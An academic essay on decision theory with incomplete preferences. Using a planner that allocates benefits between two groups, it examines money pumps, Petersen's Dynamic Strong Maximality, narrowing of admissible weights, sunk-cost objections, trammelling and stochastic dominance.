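Proposition 1 does not contradict Gustafsson's tree of four offers, a forcing money pump against preferential gaps, because that tree forces a loss only on an agent that looks ahead and takes precautions. An agent that considers one step at a time would refuse A− because it already holds A.

Proposition 2 covers the naive planner, which could end at A− in the short tree when it had no memory. With the new rule, it can reach A or B in that tree, and B or A+ in the tree with A+. Every outcome that was maximal at the start remains permissible, so the planner keeps all the freedom that the gaps in its ranking initially gave it. Petersen calls the result unsurprising.

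Hammond's tree, where the planner first chooses between a menu of A− and B and a menu of A and B−, helps explain Proposition 4. A planner with foresight has to predict what it will choose from each menu. When two options are unranked, the standard method is to solve a separate case for each possible choice. In one case, the planner takes A− from the first menu and B− from the second. A− and B− are unranked, so the planner may choose either menu and suffer the loss.

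The planner can go wrong because it compares A− only with B in the first menu, and B− only with A in the second. Under the new rule, it also compares each option with those available at the start. It drops A− because of A and B− because of B, which leaves a choice between B in the first menu and A in the second. Proposition 5 guarantees this kind of repair in general.

When chance affects the outcome, a planner that compared its results with forgone allocations could be left with no permissible option. Suppose that giving up A leads to B nine times in ten, but one time in ten a flood leaves only a choice between A− and A−−. Both are worse than A, so a planner that applied Thornley's policy to final allocations would have to reject both. Under Petersen's rule, the planner compares whole plans instead. Giving up A and taking A− after a flood gives (5.45, 9.45) on average, which is unranked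 against A. Taking A−− after a flood gives (5.4, 9.4), which is worse than the plan with A−, so the planner should take A− if there is a flood.

Proposition 3 relies on three assumptions:

- The agent values a plan by averaging over what the plan would do in each event.
- Its ranking of plans stays the same as it moves through the tree.
- The probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

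Petersen also assumes that the agent has precise beliefs about chance events, so gaps in its ranking come only from its values. A planner with a range of weights and precise probabilities fits this description.

The last assumption fails if the probability of a second round of grants depends on how the planner intends to use them. For example, a donor may be more likely to fund a second round if they expect the planner to spend the money on group 2. Proposition 6 covers such cases if the agent uses foresight.

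A stable ranking is the hardest assumption for planners to satisfy. In the earlier example, the successor, who puts a weight of 0.6 on group 1, arrives after the first official has switched to B. The successor prefers A− to B, but respecting the record of forgone allocations means avoiding A−, since A was better by anyone's weights. Petersen's guarantee that the rule never requires acting against a preference does not extend to a change of officials with different values.

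A resolute agent gets the same protection more directly, since it never carries out a plan that was worse than another from the start. Petersen omits the proof. But a record has a practical advantage over a plan, because an official who inherits the list of forgone allocations can apply it to an offer that nobody foresaw, without knowing what the previous official intended.

### When benefits add up

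Grants raise a further difficulty, because what the planner turned down is only part of an allocation. Suppose the planner has chosen (0, 2) over (3, 0) and now has to choose between (2, 0) and (1, 0). Both are worse than (3, 0), so if the planner applied Thornley's policy to single grants, it could choose neither, although (2, 0) is plainly right.

The planner should instead compare totals. In the original example, the second choice is between (2, 0) and (0, 3), which give totals of (2, 2) and (0, 5). The planner can work out that the grant it turned down would have combined with (0, 3) to give (3, 3). Because (3, 3) is better than (2, 2), the planner must choose (0, 3) and end with (0, 5).

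To do this in general, the planner has to combine every option it has passed up with every other, so the number of totals to check grows as fast as the number of plans does for a resolute planner.

A worse problem is that a planner without foresight can reach a point where every choice gives a dominated total. Suppose it chooses (2, 2) from a menu of (5, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 2), none of which is better than another. It must then unexpectedly choose between (2.5, 0) and (0, 2.5).

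| Second grant | Total after (2, 2) | A better total it passed up |
|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0) | (4.5, 2) | (5, 2.5), from (5, 0) and (0, 2.5) |
| (0, 2.5) | (2, 4.5) | (2.5, 5), from (0, 5) and (2.5, 0) |

Memory could prevent the loss when the planner was trading one allocation for another, but it cannot here, because the loss is unavoidable by the second grant. The loss stems from (2, 2), which does not have the highest score at any weight.

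### Narrowing the weights

The planner can avoid both problems by keeping a record of weights in place of a record of options:

1. Start with all the admissible weights.
2. From each menu, choose an option that has the highest score at one or more of the remaining weights.
3. Discard the weights at which some other option in that menu scored higher.

In the original example, (0, 2) has the highest score only when w is 0.4 or less. If the planner chooses it, the range of weights narrows from 1/3–2/3 to 1/3–0.4. At every weight in that range, (0, 3) scores higher than (2, 0), so the planner must choose (0, 3), for a total of (0, 5).

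| First grant | Weights left | Second grant | Weights left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 1/3 to 0.4 | (0, 3) | 1/3 to 0.4 | (0, 5) |
| (3, 0) | 0.4 to 2/3 | (0, 3) | 0.4 to 0.6 | (3, 3) |
| (3, 0) | 0.4 to 2/3 | (2, 0) | 0.6 to 2/3 | (5, 0) |

The planner can still reach all three undominated totals, and it can no longer reach (2, 2).

The rule works for any number of grants, provided that no choice affects a later menu. The planner never discards its last weight, because it only chooses options that score highest at some remaining weight. So there is always at least one weight at which every choice so far had the highest score. By the earlier argument about fixed weights, the total also has the highest score at that weight. No other total therefore scores higher at every admissible weight, so the final total is neither Pareto-dominated nor worse than any other by the planner's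 original ranking.

With two groups, the planner needs to remember only two numbers, the ends of the remaining range. Two offices that make grants separately could avoid the total of (2, 2) if the first told the second which range remained. With three or more groups, the range becomes a region, and each choice adds a few linear inequalities that bound what remains of it.

The same rule stops the planner from moving from B to A− in the short tree. If it switches from A to B, it keeps only weights of 0.5 or less, and A− beats B only at weights above 0.55. But the rule doesn't help the planner find A+, because in that case the first choice determines what it can choose next. In such trees, the planner has to apply the rule to whole plans.

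### The same problem with probabilities

Philosophers have debated a case similar to the two grants, with possible states of the world in place of groups and probabilities in place of weights. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, imagines an agent who is offered two bets on a proposition H, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. An agent who accepts both is certain to gain $5, so rejecting both is worse whatever happens.

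Now suppose that the agent's probability for H is the whole range from 10 to 80 percent. Rejecting bet A makes sense only if the probability is at least 60 percent, and rejecting bet B only if it is at most 40 percent. Both thresholds are inside the range. Elga finds that decision rules proposed by Isaac Levi, Peter Walley, I. J. Good and several others permit the agent to reject both bets. He thinks this is absurd and concludes that perfectly rational agents have precise probabilities.

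Narrowing would prevent the loss without requiring the agent to start with precise probabilities. An agent that rejects bet A keeps only probabilities from 60 to 80 percent, and it must accept bet B at all of them. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, likewise argue against Elga that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

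One of Elga's objections to a different remedy also helps the case for narrowing. A strict rule might require the agent to bet as if its probability were the midpoint of the range, here 45 percent. Elga replies that if the evidence is too vague to settle a precise probability, it would be strange for it to settle precise betting odds. Under narrowing, the odds depend on the agent's earlier choices as well as the range, so a different first choice would have left different odds open.

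Levi would have rejected narrowing. He accepted that his theory allows an agent to reject both bets. He thought a rational agent's two choices need not both be best at the same probability, and that requiring this would bring "an excessive rigidity" to our judgements over time.

Levi's complaint about rigidity has some merit when applied to the planner. Suppose the planner first chooses (0, 0.02) over (0.03, 0), which again leaves only weights of 0.4 or less. It later has to choose between (300, 0) and (0, 250). These are unranked at its original weights, but (0, 250) ranks higher at every remaining weight, so a very large grant is determined by an earlier choice of almost no importance. The planner doesn't need to restrict its weights this way to avoid a dominated total. It could have chosen (300, 0) for a total of (300, 0.02), and its original ranking places no available total above that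 one.

A planner could reasonably leave very small grants out of the rule. The most it can lose, measured at a weight that supports all its other choices, is the total difference those grants could have made. It should still keep count of them, since ten thousand small grants may matter as much as one large one.

Narrowing has another limitation when chance decides which choice the planner faces. In the earlier example, the planner makes only one of the two grants, and a coin decides which. If it is disposed to choose (0, 2) after heads and (2, 0) after tails, it never breaks the rule, because it makes only one choice and starts with its full range of weights. Yet the opposite choices would have given both groups a higher expected benefit. To prevent this, the planner has to narrow its weights before the coin lands, by choosing a plan that is best under one of them.

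## Where the fault lies when every step was permitted

Plans, records and narrowed weights can each stop a planner from moving from A = (10, 5) to B = (5, 10) and then to A− = (9.5, 4.5). Without them, a planner can make both moves without breaking the Maximization Rule and leave each group half a unit worse off than under A. The planner needs these safeguards only if something was wrong with the moves, and in that case we should be able to say what. Some philosophers blame the first move, some the second, and some the two together. Others hold that the planner made no mistake.

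### The first step

Gustafsson first considers what the planner could regret. Suppose it has ended at A−. It has nothing to regret at node 2, where it turned down only B, which it does not prefer to A−. But at node 1 it turned down A, which it prefers to A−.

This explains what is wrong with leaving A and going on to A−, but not what is wrong with leaving A and stopping at B. In earlier work, Gustafsson held that leaving A was irrational if the agent went on to take A−, but fine if the agent then took B. He now rejects this view because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on later events, which Future-Choice Independence rules out. A planner that stops at B has therefore made the same mistake as one that ends at A−.

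That is a high price, because B is maximal and a planner that reaches it still counts as having chosen irrationally.

The argument also does not cover Hammond's tree, where neither menu is a safer first step than the other and, as Gustafsson accepts, the precaution principle is no help. Yet the planner can still pick the menu with A− and then take A−. Gustafsson's principle that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice has an exception for agents whose preferences are themselves irrational. His overall argument concludes that a planner with a gap in its ranking is such an agent, because it violates a requirement of rationality for as long as it has the gap. Someone who wants to allow gaps and blame only the first step cannot explain where the fault lies in Hammond's tree.

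### The last step

A story by the philosopher Brian Hedden has the same structure as Hammond's tree and makes the last step look like the mistake. In Seamus Bradley's retelling in *Pick the sugar*, you cannot rank a safari against a scuba diving holiday, and adding $50 to either one does not change that. The tickets for each holiday are in a separate box. On Monday you put $50 into one of the boxes, and on Tuesday you choose a box to take. It does not matter which box you put the money in, but if you put it with the safari tickets and then take the scuba tickets, you have given up $50 for nothing.

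A planner could do the same with a building project. Suppose it will put a clinic either in group 1's district, which gives A, or in group 2's, which gives B. It first pays to survey one site, and the survey adds half a unit to each group's benefit if the clinic is built there. The planner surveys group 1's site and then builds on group 2's. The result is (5, 10), but surveying group 2's site and building there would have given (5.5, 10.5). Surveying either site was reasonable, so any mistake seems to have been building on the unsurveyed site.

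Thornley's policy of remembering forgone options also implies that the mistake is there. The same verdict follows if the planner assumes that its earlier choice was rational and acts consistently with that assumption. In the short tree, leaving A made sense only if the planner was going to take B, so it should take B. Gustafsson replies that assuming other players' past moves were rational is useful in game theory because it helps predict what they will do next, but at the last node the planner has nothing left to predict.

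Seamus Bradley sets out the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true:

- Preferences can have gaps.
- An option is permissible if nothing available is strictly preferred to it.
- Taking the holiday without the money on Tuesday is impermissible.

Peterson and Elga give up the first claim. Bradley gives up the second, which is half of the Maximization Rule, because he finds the other two more plausible.

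The main argument against blaming the last step is that doing so treats identical choices differently. Suppose two planners hold B, one because it gave up A and the other because it never had anything else, and each is offered A−. The planner that started with B may accept, since A− and B are unranked. If the planner that gave up A must refuse, the two are held to different standards even though their options are the same. Elga objects to such differences when nothing in the agent's present preferences explains them. Hedden argues more generally that what it is rational to do depends only on one's present state of mind. On this view, having given up A can matter only if it changes what the planner thinks or wants when it is offered A−.

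### Is the lost allocation a sunk cost?

By the time the planner compares B with A−, it can no longer have A, and critics say that caring about A at that point is the sunk-cost fallacy. Yan makes this charge in *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice*, using an example from David Ramsey Steele. Hillary has paid for half of a canal and wonders whether to finish it. If finishing it would not be worthwhile had the first half been a natural feature of the landscape, then it is not worthwhile now, however much Hillary has spent. Yan regards a forgone option as the same kind of sunk cost, except that the agent has lost an opportunity rather than money.

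If Hillary finishes the canal only because of what she has spent, she takes the worse of her remaining options. But a planner that keeps B because it gave up A does not take a worse option, since A− is no better than B. It uses its past choice only to decide between options that its ranking leaves unordered.

Yan accepts the difference but denies that it helps. Suppose finishing the canal and abandoning it are equally good. Hillary may then finish it because she has already dug half, just as she may toss a coin, but it would be strange to say she must. Similarly, a planner may let A settle the choice between B and A−. To show that taking A− is a mistake, one would have to show that the planner must let A settle the choice.

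The canal with equally good options is a poor guide here because its options are tied, whereas the planner's ranking has a gap. A planner that ignores its history when allocations tie loses nothing, since each swap leaves it with something exactly as good as what it had, but one that ignores its history across gaps can end up at A−. The planner therefore has a reason to remember forgone allocations across gaps that it lacks for ties, and we cannot judge the strength of that reason from our reaction to Hillary's tie. Yan could answer that this is a reason to have a policy of remembering, and that it no longer applies at node 2, where no choice will bring A back. Gustafsson draws the line in the same place, holding that it is irrational to pay for something you could keep for free, but need not be once you can no longer have it for free.

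In Machina's example, a mother tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat, then gives it to the winner. The example seems to show that possibilities can matter even after they are lost. Once Abigail has won, Benjamin can no longer win that toss. If the mother considered only what was still open, she would face the same choice as before the toss and should want to toss again.

Gustafsson's reply, that giving the treat to Benjamin would now be unfair, relies on the rule that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. A rational person may care about fairness, but Gustafsson thinks they would not care, for its own sake, about having once been able to get A. He thinks Machina has shown that the value of the agent's current options can depend on what the agent did earlier, but not that it can depend on what the agent could have chosen but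 didn't.

The reply works for the mother, but it allows some facts about the past to count. Abigail gets the same treat whether she wins a coin toss or her mother picks her on a whim, so the two cases differ only in their history. Gustafsson therefore cannot dismiss "A− when everyone could have had A" merely because it differs from plain A− in the same way. He has to say that this difference in history is not worth caring about, and he acknowledges that ruling out preferences on such grounds goes beyond a purely formal decision theory. That judgement is plausible for a person who has wasted only their own money.

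### The two steps together

Perhaps the two steps were a mistake together, though neither was a mistake on its own. Gustafsson discusses a case of this kind, which Rabinowicz proposed as a counterexample to Gustafsson's view. In terms of the planner's weights, the ranking from best to worst is B, A, A− when w is 1/3 and A, A−, B when w is 2/3. B is better than A under the first weight, and A− is better than B under the second, so neither the step from A to B nor the step from B to A− is irrational. But A is better than A− under both weights, so the sequence is irrational. If this is right, a sequence can be faulty without containing a faulty step, and Gustafsson's argument against the first step fails.

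Gustafsson objects that the agent in the example considers each offer as if no other would follow, which is poor reasoning if it knows what is coming. Rabinowicz has suggested repairing this by supposing that the agent is wrongly confident that it will stop at B. Gustafsson then relies on his main argument, which is about guidance. Nobody chooses a whole sequence at once, so if every choice in it is permitted, a ban on the sequence never directs the agent to choose differently at any point. If the ban does direct the planner to refuse A− at node 2, then taking A− was irrational and the sequence contained a faulty step.

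Yan presses a similar point by asking what the planner should do at node 2, when it may take A− as far as that choice goes but would complete an irrational sequence by doing so. There are three possibilities:

- **Neither verdict prevails.** Every choice completes a great many sequences, from the last two choices up to everything the agent has ever done, so rationality breaks up into countless separate verdicts with no overall answer.
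- **The verdict on the single choice always prevails.** Calling the sequence irrational then makes no difference to what anyone should do.
- **The verdict on the sequence sometimes prevails.** An option the planner gave up earlier then affects what it should do now, and the sunk-cost charge returns.

The idea that the pair is at fault looks better if a gap is a case of vagueness, as Broome believes. Yan notes that someone with this view could call each choice indeterminate and the sequence determinately irrational, because no single way of making "better" precise supports both steps. The planner's weights support a slightly stronger claim:

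| Weight on group 1 | Moving from A to B | Moving from B to A− |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Improvement | Worsening |
| Between 0.5 and 0.55 | Worsening | Worsening |
| Above 0.55 | Worsening | Improvement |

At every admissible weight, at least one of the steps made things worse, but neither step made things worse at every weight. (At exactly 0.5 or 0.55, one step made things worse and the other made them neither better nor worse.) On the vagueness reading, it is true that the planner took a step for the worse, although there is no fact about which step it was. If the planner is instead ignorant of a correct weight, there is a fact about which step it was, but the planner cannot know it. We can't make either claim if A and B are on a par or incomparable, because then no single weight is the right one. Even on the vagueness reading, the planner at node 2 still doesn't know what to do, so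 Yan's question remains.

In *Are intentions reasons?*, Broome (2001) applies the title question to cases like these, where values are incommensurable. If Abraham's decision to sacrifice Isaac had given him a new reason to go through with it, that would explain why he should not turn back at the mountain. But Broome denies that people can create a reason to do something merely by intending to do it.

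Broome's later requirement is weaker. As *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality* (Altner 2021) describes it, people must go on intending what they have decided to do unless they reconsider, or come to believe that they have done it or cannot do it. Abraham would then be irrational if he let his intention lapse along the road without thinking about it. But if he reconsiders at the mountain, he may turn back, and neither of his steps breaks the requirement.

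Altner finds Broome's requirement too permissive. He adapts Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in occupied France, here called Paula, who cannot rank joining the Free French against staying to care for her mother. Paula decides to join, reconsiders that evening and decides to stay, then reconsiders again the next day, and so on until it is too late to do either. She has met the requirement throughout, yet something has plainly gone wrong. Altner proposes that people should reconsider in light of new information only if that information would have changed their overall assessment when they first deliberated.

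Altner's proposal would stop a planner that had decided to take B and keep it, because the planner knew about A− from the start. But the proposal makes reopening the question at node 2 a fault, so the bad sequence now contains a bad step. It also provides no objection to a planner that moved to B without deciding what to do next.

### No mistake

Yan concludes that the planner did nothing irrational. His argument starts from three principles, each of which seems right on its own:

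1. When no risk is involved, it is less rational to carry out a sequence of choices that one knows will end worse than some other available sequence than to carry out one that one does not know will end worse than any other.
2. If one sequence is more rational than another, some of the choices in them must differ in a way that favours the more rational sequence.
3. If only the value of the options matters and one option is more rational to choose than another, some difference in how the available options compare must favour it.

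To see the conflict, imagine two planners. The first gave up A+ = (10.5, 5.5) for B and can now swap B for A. By principle 1, keeping B makes the sequence more rational than swapping does, because swapping would leave the planner with A, which is worse than the A+ it gave up. Both sequences start with the same choice, so by principle 2 the difference must lie in the second choice, and keeping B must be more rational than taking A.

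The other planner has passed up B+ = (5.5, 10.5) to take A, and may now swap A for B. By the same reasoning, keeping A must be more rational than swapping it for B. By principle 3, the comparison between A and B must then favour B in one case and A in the other, which is impossible because both planners are choosing between the same two allocations.

Yan thinks that giving up principle 2 leads to the three unattractive possibilities at node 2, and that giving up principle 3 leads to the sunk-cost fallacy. Yan therefore rejects principle 1, and supports this with a comparison to game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. On the standard analysis, neither player is irrational for defecting.

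Hedden makes a similar comparison, and Gustafsson replies that a prisoner's dilemma arises only because the players want different things. The planners at nodes 1 and 2 have the same preferences, and the later one knows exactly what the earlier one did, so they should have no trouble coordinating.

The first part of this reply does not apply to Yan's main example. Two parents with identical preferences choose on behalf of their child. The first picks A or B. The second decides whether to keep that pick or swap it for a worse version of the alternative. Whatever one parent does, the other has no preference between the two possible results, so neither has any incentive to change their choice. If the parents pick B and then swap it for A−, the child gets something worse than A, which the parents could have provided, but Yan sees neither parent's choice as irrational. He argues that the same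 is true if one person makes both choices, or if the second parent learns what the first one picked.

The lack of an incentive to change is a weak test, though. Suppose two people want to meet and both prefer a café to a bus stop. If each expects the other at the bus stop, neither has an incentive to go elsewhere, but they would have been foolish to arrange to meet there. The parents could likewise agree in advance to keep whatever the first one picks. They would do well to make that agreement, but Yan can accept this without accepting that the second parent, faced with B and A−, has a reason to keep it.

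Gustafsson denies that ending with less than one could have had is always a fault, because sensible agents who face an endless series of improvements would then be at fault. Suppose a planner can add a unit to each group's benefit for every day it waits, but nobody gets anything if it waits forever. Whatever day it stops, it could have made everyone better off by waiting another day. This planner is not at fault under Yan's principle 1, because every sequence open to it ends worse than some other. The planner in the short tree has no such excuse, since A was available and nothing was better.

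### When the loss falls on other people

Yan asks whether the parents were rational, but their child might have a different complaint. People who trade A for A− for themselves bear the whole loss, while a planner who makes the same trade imposes the loss on others who took no part in the choice. Those people can later object that both groups would have had more under A. What the planner owes them is a separate question from whether it chose rationally.

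If the planner stops at B, group 1 has lost 5 units. Its members may resent the bargain, but the planner can tell them that their loss allowed group 2 to gain 5. At A−, each group has half a unit less than at A, so the planner cannot name anyone who gained, and "nothing went wrong" is a poor answer to either group.

The last step was not necessarily the mistake. Moving from B to A− raises group 1 from 5 to 9.5 and lowers group 2 from 10 to 4.5. Both groups agree that A was better than A−, but A is gone, and they disagree about whether to keep B or move to A−. If the planner keeps B only because taking A− would make its record look wasteful, group 1 misses out on 4.5 units for that reason alone. The objection that this honors sunk costs is as strong against a planner as against a private person.

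The need for consistency gives a planner a better reason to remember its earlier choices. Public bodies often have to give reasons for their decisions and explain any changes. Suppose the planner defended leaving A by saying that group 2's gain of 5 was worth at least as much as group 1's loss of 5. To defend taking A−, it would have to say that a gain of 4.5 for group 1 is worth at least as much as a loss of 5.5 for group 2. No relative weight on the two groups makes both claims true. This objection does not depend on A having once been available, so it is not a sunk-cost argument. The planner can avoid the contradiction by admitting that it picked between allocations it could not rank. That may be honest, but it is harder to accept from a public body whose picks have left everyone worse off.

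People may also have relied on the earlier decision. If group 2 prepared for B, its loss from the wasted preparations is part of the outcome of switching, and even Gustafsson would count it. With the planner's weights, however, B would rank above the switch only if group 2 lost more than 3.5 units this way.

The complaint is easiest to separate from sunk costs when the choices have no order. Two offices that each make a grant at the same time can leave the groups with (2, 2) when (3, 3) was possible. Neither office gave anything up earlier, so neither can commit the sunk-cost fallacy, and neither made the first or the last choice. Both groups can still complain. If anyone is at fault, it is most likely whoever chose to let the offices decide separately without giving them a common weight.

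## Whether avoiding dominated outcomes fills in the ranking

Two offices that share a weight will not waste benefits, but a shared weight also fills the gap in the ranking. The planner's other safeguards may do the same thing more slowly. As the planner remembers what it gave up, or discards weights, fewer of its later choices stay open. Eventually it may choose as though it had ranked every pair from the start. This would defeat the purpose if the planner left pairs unranked to avoid taking sides between groups.

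### A contract between two weights

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that gaps in a ranking tend to close because an agent gains by closing them. They treat an agent with gaps as a committee whose members each have a complete ranking and a veto. In their example, John and David share a pizza and receive random offers to swap its topping, which they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John ranks anchovy below these two and David ranks it above them, so John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gives up his veto, the pizza can go from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni, and both are better off.

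The planner becomes such a committee if one member uses a weight of 1/3 and the other a weight of 2/3. Both prefer A+ = (10.5, 5.5) to A = (10, 5), but one vetoes swapping A for B = (5, 10) and the other vetoes swapping B for A+. Suppose the planner oversees 80 districts, 40 at A and 40 at B. Each district at A receives an offer of B, and then each district at B receives an offer of A+. The vetoes block every swap. Under a contract, the planner accepts every offer of B and a random half of the offers of A+. It ends with 40 districts at B and 40 at A+, so each group gains 20 units in total.

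The random half keeps the contract attractive to both members. If the planner accepted every offer of A+, all 80 districts would end at A+, and the member with a weight of 1/3 would get a total score of 573, compared with 600 without a contract.

In effect, the two members have agreed on weights. A planner prefers B to A and A+ to B only if w is between 0.45 and 0.5, and it prefers B to both A and A+ if w is below 0.45. Accepting half the offers of A+ therefore has the same result as using a weight of 0.47 in half the districts and 0.4 in the rest.

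Wentworth and Lorell argue that a gain of this kind is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can rank neither against a third. If there is no such trio, a utility function can describe the agent's choices. They conclude that gaps in a ranking are unstable, because the agent will keep making contracts until no such trio remains.

They present this argument as intuitive rather than rigorous and list several weaknesses. It assumes that the members agree about which offers are likely and that their bargaining doesn't break down. It also assumes that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. A reader of the essay added that many choices are irreversible. If nobody can move a hospital once it is built, the offer that would repay the member who gave way may never come. Wentworth replied that the committee could still complete its ranking, because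 it would only be adding a preference that it never acts on. However, the committee would gain nothing from adding such a preference.

### What the Caprice Rule leaves to gain

Thornley replied that the committee misses the improvement only because of its veto rule. A planner that follows the Caprice Rule, which excludes any series of choices that ends worse than another available series, never stops at A if it can foresee the offer of A+. It moves to B and then either stays there or goes on to A+. The contract was supposed to move districts from A to A+, but under this rule no districts are left at A.

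If the planner cannot foresee the offer, it may stop at A, but it will not know what it missed and so has no reason to change its ranking. Thornley concludes that planners are not under pressure to fill the gaps in their rankings, whether or not they can foresee the offer.

Someone with foresight may set the ranking for an agent that lacks foresight, as when a legislature writes rules for officials who take each offer as it comes. Thornley accepts that such a designer may gain by filling gaps in the ranking, but only if it can predict which offers are more likely. Suppose officials must choose between A and B, and one choice leads to an offer of a better version of the other. In half of cases, choosing B leads to an offer of A+, and choosing A leads to no further offer. In the other half, choosing A leads to an offer of B+ = (5.5, 10.5), and choosing B leads to no further offer. The legislature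 does not know which case the officials will face.

Officials who always choose A will miss A+ half the time, and those who always choose B will miss B+ just as often. Any mixture of the two has the same chance of missing an improvement, so filling the gap in the ranking does not lower that chance. But if B leads to A+ in 60 percent of cases, always choosing B lowers the chance to 40 percent.

Another reader suggested that the Caprice Rule completes the ranking one choice at a time, because each pick between unranked options adds a preference that binds the agent later. Thornley partly agreed, but he thinks the ranking becomes complete only once the agent has faced a wide enough range of options, which may take a very long time or never happen. He also concedes that an agent following the rule would not mind having the gaps in its ranking filled, since this would never make it do anything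 it now disprefers.

### Petersen on trammelling

Petersen uses the word trammelling for when repeated choice shrinks the set of options that an agent with gaps in its ranking is willing to pick. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he asks whether his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, causes trammelling.

Petersen argues that avoiding dominated outcomes does not fill in the ranking if the planner knows its decision tree. He imagines a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away. Once the mule starts walking, an onlooker can predict where it will end up, but the mule was free to set off in either direction. Likewise, a planner that has moved from A to B will certainly refuse A− = (9.5, 4.5), but A− was never an acceptable result, so the planner has lost no freedom.

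This argument fails when choices appear that the planner had not imagined. Petersen proves results for these cases, leaving chance events aside. His Proposition 7 covers unexpected choices that bring no new outcomes. Suppose the planner takes B, thinking the choice is final, and then finds that it can still swap B for A. It may keep B or switch to A, just as it could have chosen either at the start.

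New outcomes can restrict the planner's choice. If A− appears unexpectedly after the planner has given up A for B, the rule requires it to keep B, although it cannot rank B against A−. But by Proposition 8, the planner may still pick any available option if the options are all unranked against one another and no outcome anywhere in its ranking is better than any of them. Suppose outcomes fall into classes, with every pair inside a class comparable and no pair from different classes comparable. Then, by Proposition 9, choice stays free among at least as many outcomes as there are classes.

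That count does not carry over to our planner, because its allocations do not fall into such classes. A and B are each comparable with (5, 5), since both rank above it, but they are not comparable with each other. Proposition 8 applies, but it protects only allocations that nothing could improve on, and almost any allocation could be improved with more resources. In practice, the planner keeps its freedom because the rule excludes an unranked allocation only if the planner has passed up something better than it. This may leave the planner many options when it is swapping one allocation for another.

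### What the planner may choose and what it does choose

Wentworth objected that Petersen had only moved the trammelling to the start. On his reading, the agent picks one of the plans its ranking permits and from then on behaves as though it had a complete ranking that favours that plan. We may not know beforehand which complete ranking that will be, but Wentworth does not think this shows that the agent's ranking still has gaps. He cares about what an agent actually does because he has in mind AI systems that should not try to influence whether people switch them off.

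Petersen answered that choices reveal less than this objection assumes. Suppose the planner takes B when A, A+ and B are available. An observer might explain this with a complete ranking that places B above A+, but the planner may take A+ the next time. A ranking that ties A+ with B would allow both choices. But B+ is better than B, so that ranking would also place B+ above A+, and the observer would wrongly predict that the planner never takes A+ when B+ is available. The planner cannot rank A+ against B+, so it may take either.

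Inferring a ranking is also difficult when the planner keeps what it has unless it is offered something better. Mu (2021), in *Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences*, models an agent that goes through a list in this way and works out which rankings could produce its choices. Our planner would end at A+ if the list were A, B, A+, but at B if it were B, A, A+.

Wentworth is right about any single series of choices. If the series ends in an allocation that was no worse than any other available one, some complete ranking fits it, so nobody could find the gaps in the planner's ranking by studying that series alone. The gaps show only in what the planner might have done instead or may do in a separate decision. If the decision will not come again, Group 1 may care little that the planner could have favoured it.

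### Gaps under risk

Uncertainty again gives the planner a reason to fill the gaps in its ranking, though a different one. If the planner holds A, and moving to B would give it an even chance of being offered A+, which it would accept, then moving means a 50% chance of ending with A+ and a 50% chance of ending with B. The planner cannot rank this gamble against A, so it may keep A.

One of Thornley's critics argued that the flip must be better because heads gives A+, which is better than A, and tails gives B, which is not worse than A. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, call the principle behind this argument Strict Statewise Maximality. It requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if its result is better in some state of nature and worse in none. If the principle is correct, a planner that keeps A makes a mistake, even though its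 ranking permits the choice.

Thornley replied that the principle leads to cyclic preferences. His cycle needs only one coin, with B− = (4.5, 9.5):

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| B for certain | B | B |
| Gamble 1 | B− | A+ |
| A for certain | A | A |
| Gamble 2 | A− | B+ |

The principle implies that each option is better than the one below it, and that gamble 2 is better than getting B for certain. The same toss settles all four options in the table, so Thornley does not need to switch the states of nature between comparisons, which the critic suspected him of doing.

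Francis and Gustafsson give a cycle in which the options are even more alike. In three equally likely states, the first gamble yields A+, B, A; the second yields A, A+, B; and the third yields B, A, A+. The principle ranks the first above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first, although all three offer the same chances of the same results. A planner that compares expected scores avoids both cycles. It counts these three gambles as equally good, and likewise the earlier gambles 1 and 2, since each of those gives both groups 7.5 on average.

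Francis and Gustafsson defend stochastic dominance instead, which requires an agent to prefer a gamble that offers better chances of results it prefers. Compare "A on heads, B on tails" with "B+ on heads, A+ on tails". Whichever way the coin lands, the two gambles' results are unranked. But the second gamble gives the improved results A+ and B+ the same chances that the first gives A and B, so stochastic dominance favours the second.

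Francis and Gustafsson start with pairs in which one result is better in every respect, such as eating an apple and eating poison. An agent should not care which side of a fair coin brings the apple and which the poison, and the same goes for an orange and poison. They add transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which lets an agent ignore states in which two gambles have the same result. It follows that the agent should not care which side brings the apple and which the orange, even if it cannot rank the fruits. "A on heads, B on tails" is then exactly as good as its reverse, and the improved gamble is better than the reverse on both sides of the coin.

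Stochastic dominance ranks some gambles but does not rank A against B. It also does not settle the choice between A and the flip between A+ and B, because choosing A guarantees an outcome at least as good as A, while the flip has only an even chance of producing one.

Lederman identifies a sharper conflict. Negative dominance, which allows no lottery to be better than another unless one of its results is, clashes with independence, the standard axiom that mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportions, does not change their order. To see the conflict, take a planner that ranks only Pareto improvements and values a lottery at its average when only one group's benefit varies:

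1. A lottery with equal chances of (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), counted as changes from the present, is exactly as good as no change.
2. Replacing (−2, 0) with (−2, 2) and (0, −2) with (2, −2) makes it better than no change.
3. The planner can average (0, 2) with (−2, 2) to get (−1, 2), and (2, 0) with (2, −2) to get (2, −1).
4. A coin flip between (−1, 2) and (2, −1) is therefore better than no change, although neither result is.

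Our planner faces the same conflict with a fair coin flip between (4, −3) and (−3, 4). The flip gives each group an average gain of half a unit, so at every admissible weight it is better than no change, but the planner cannot rank either result against no change.

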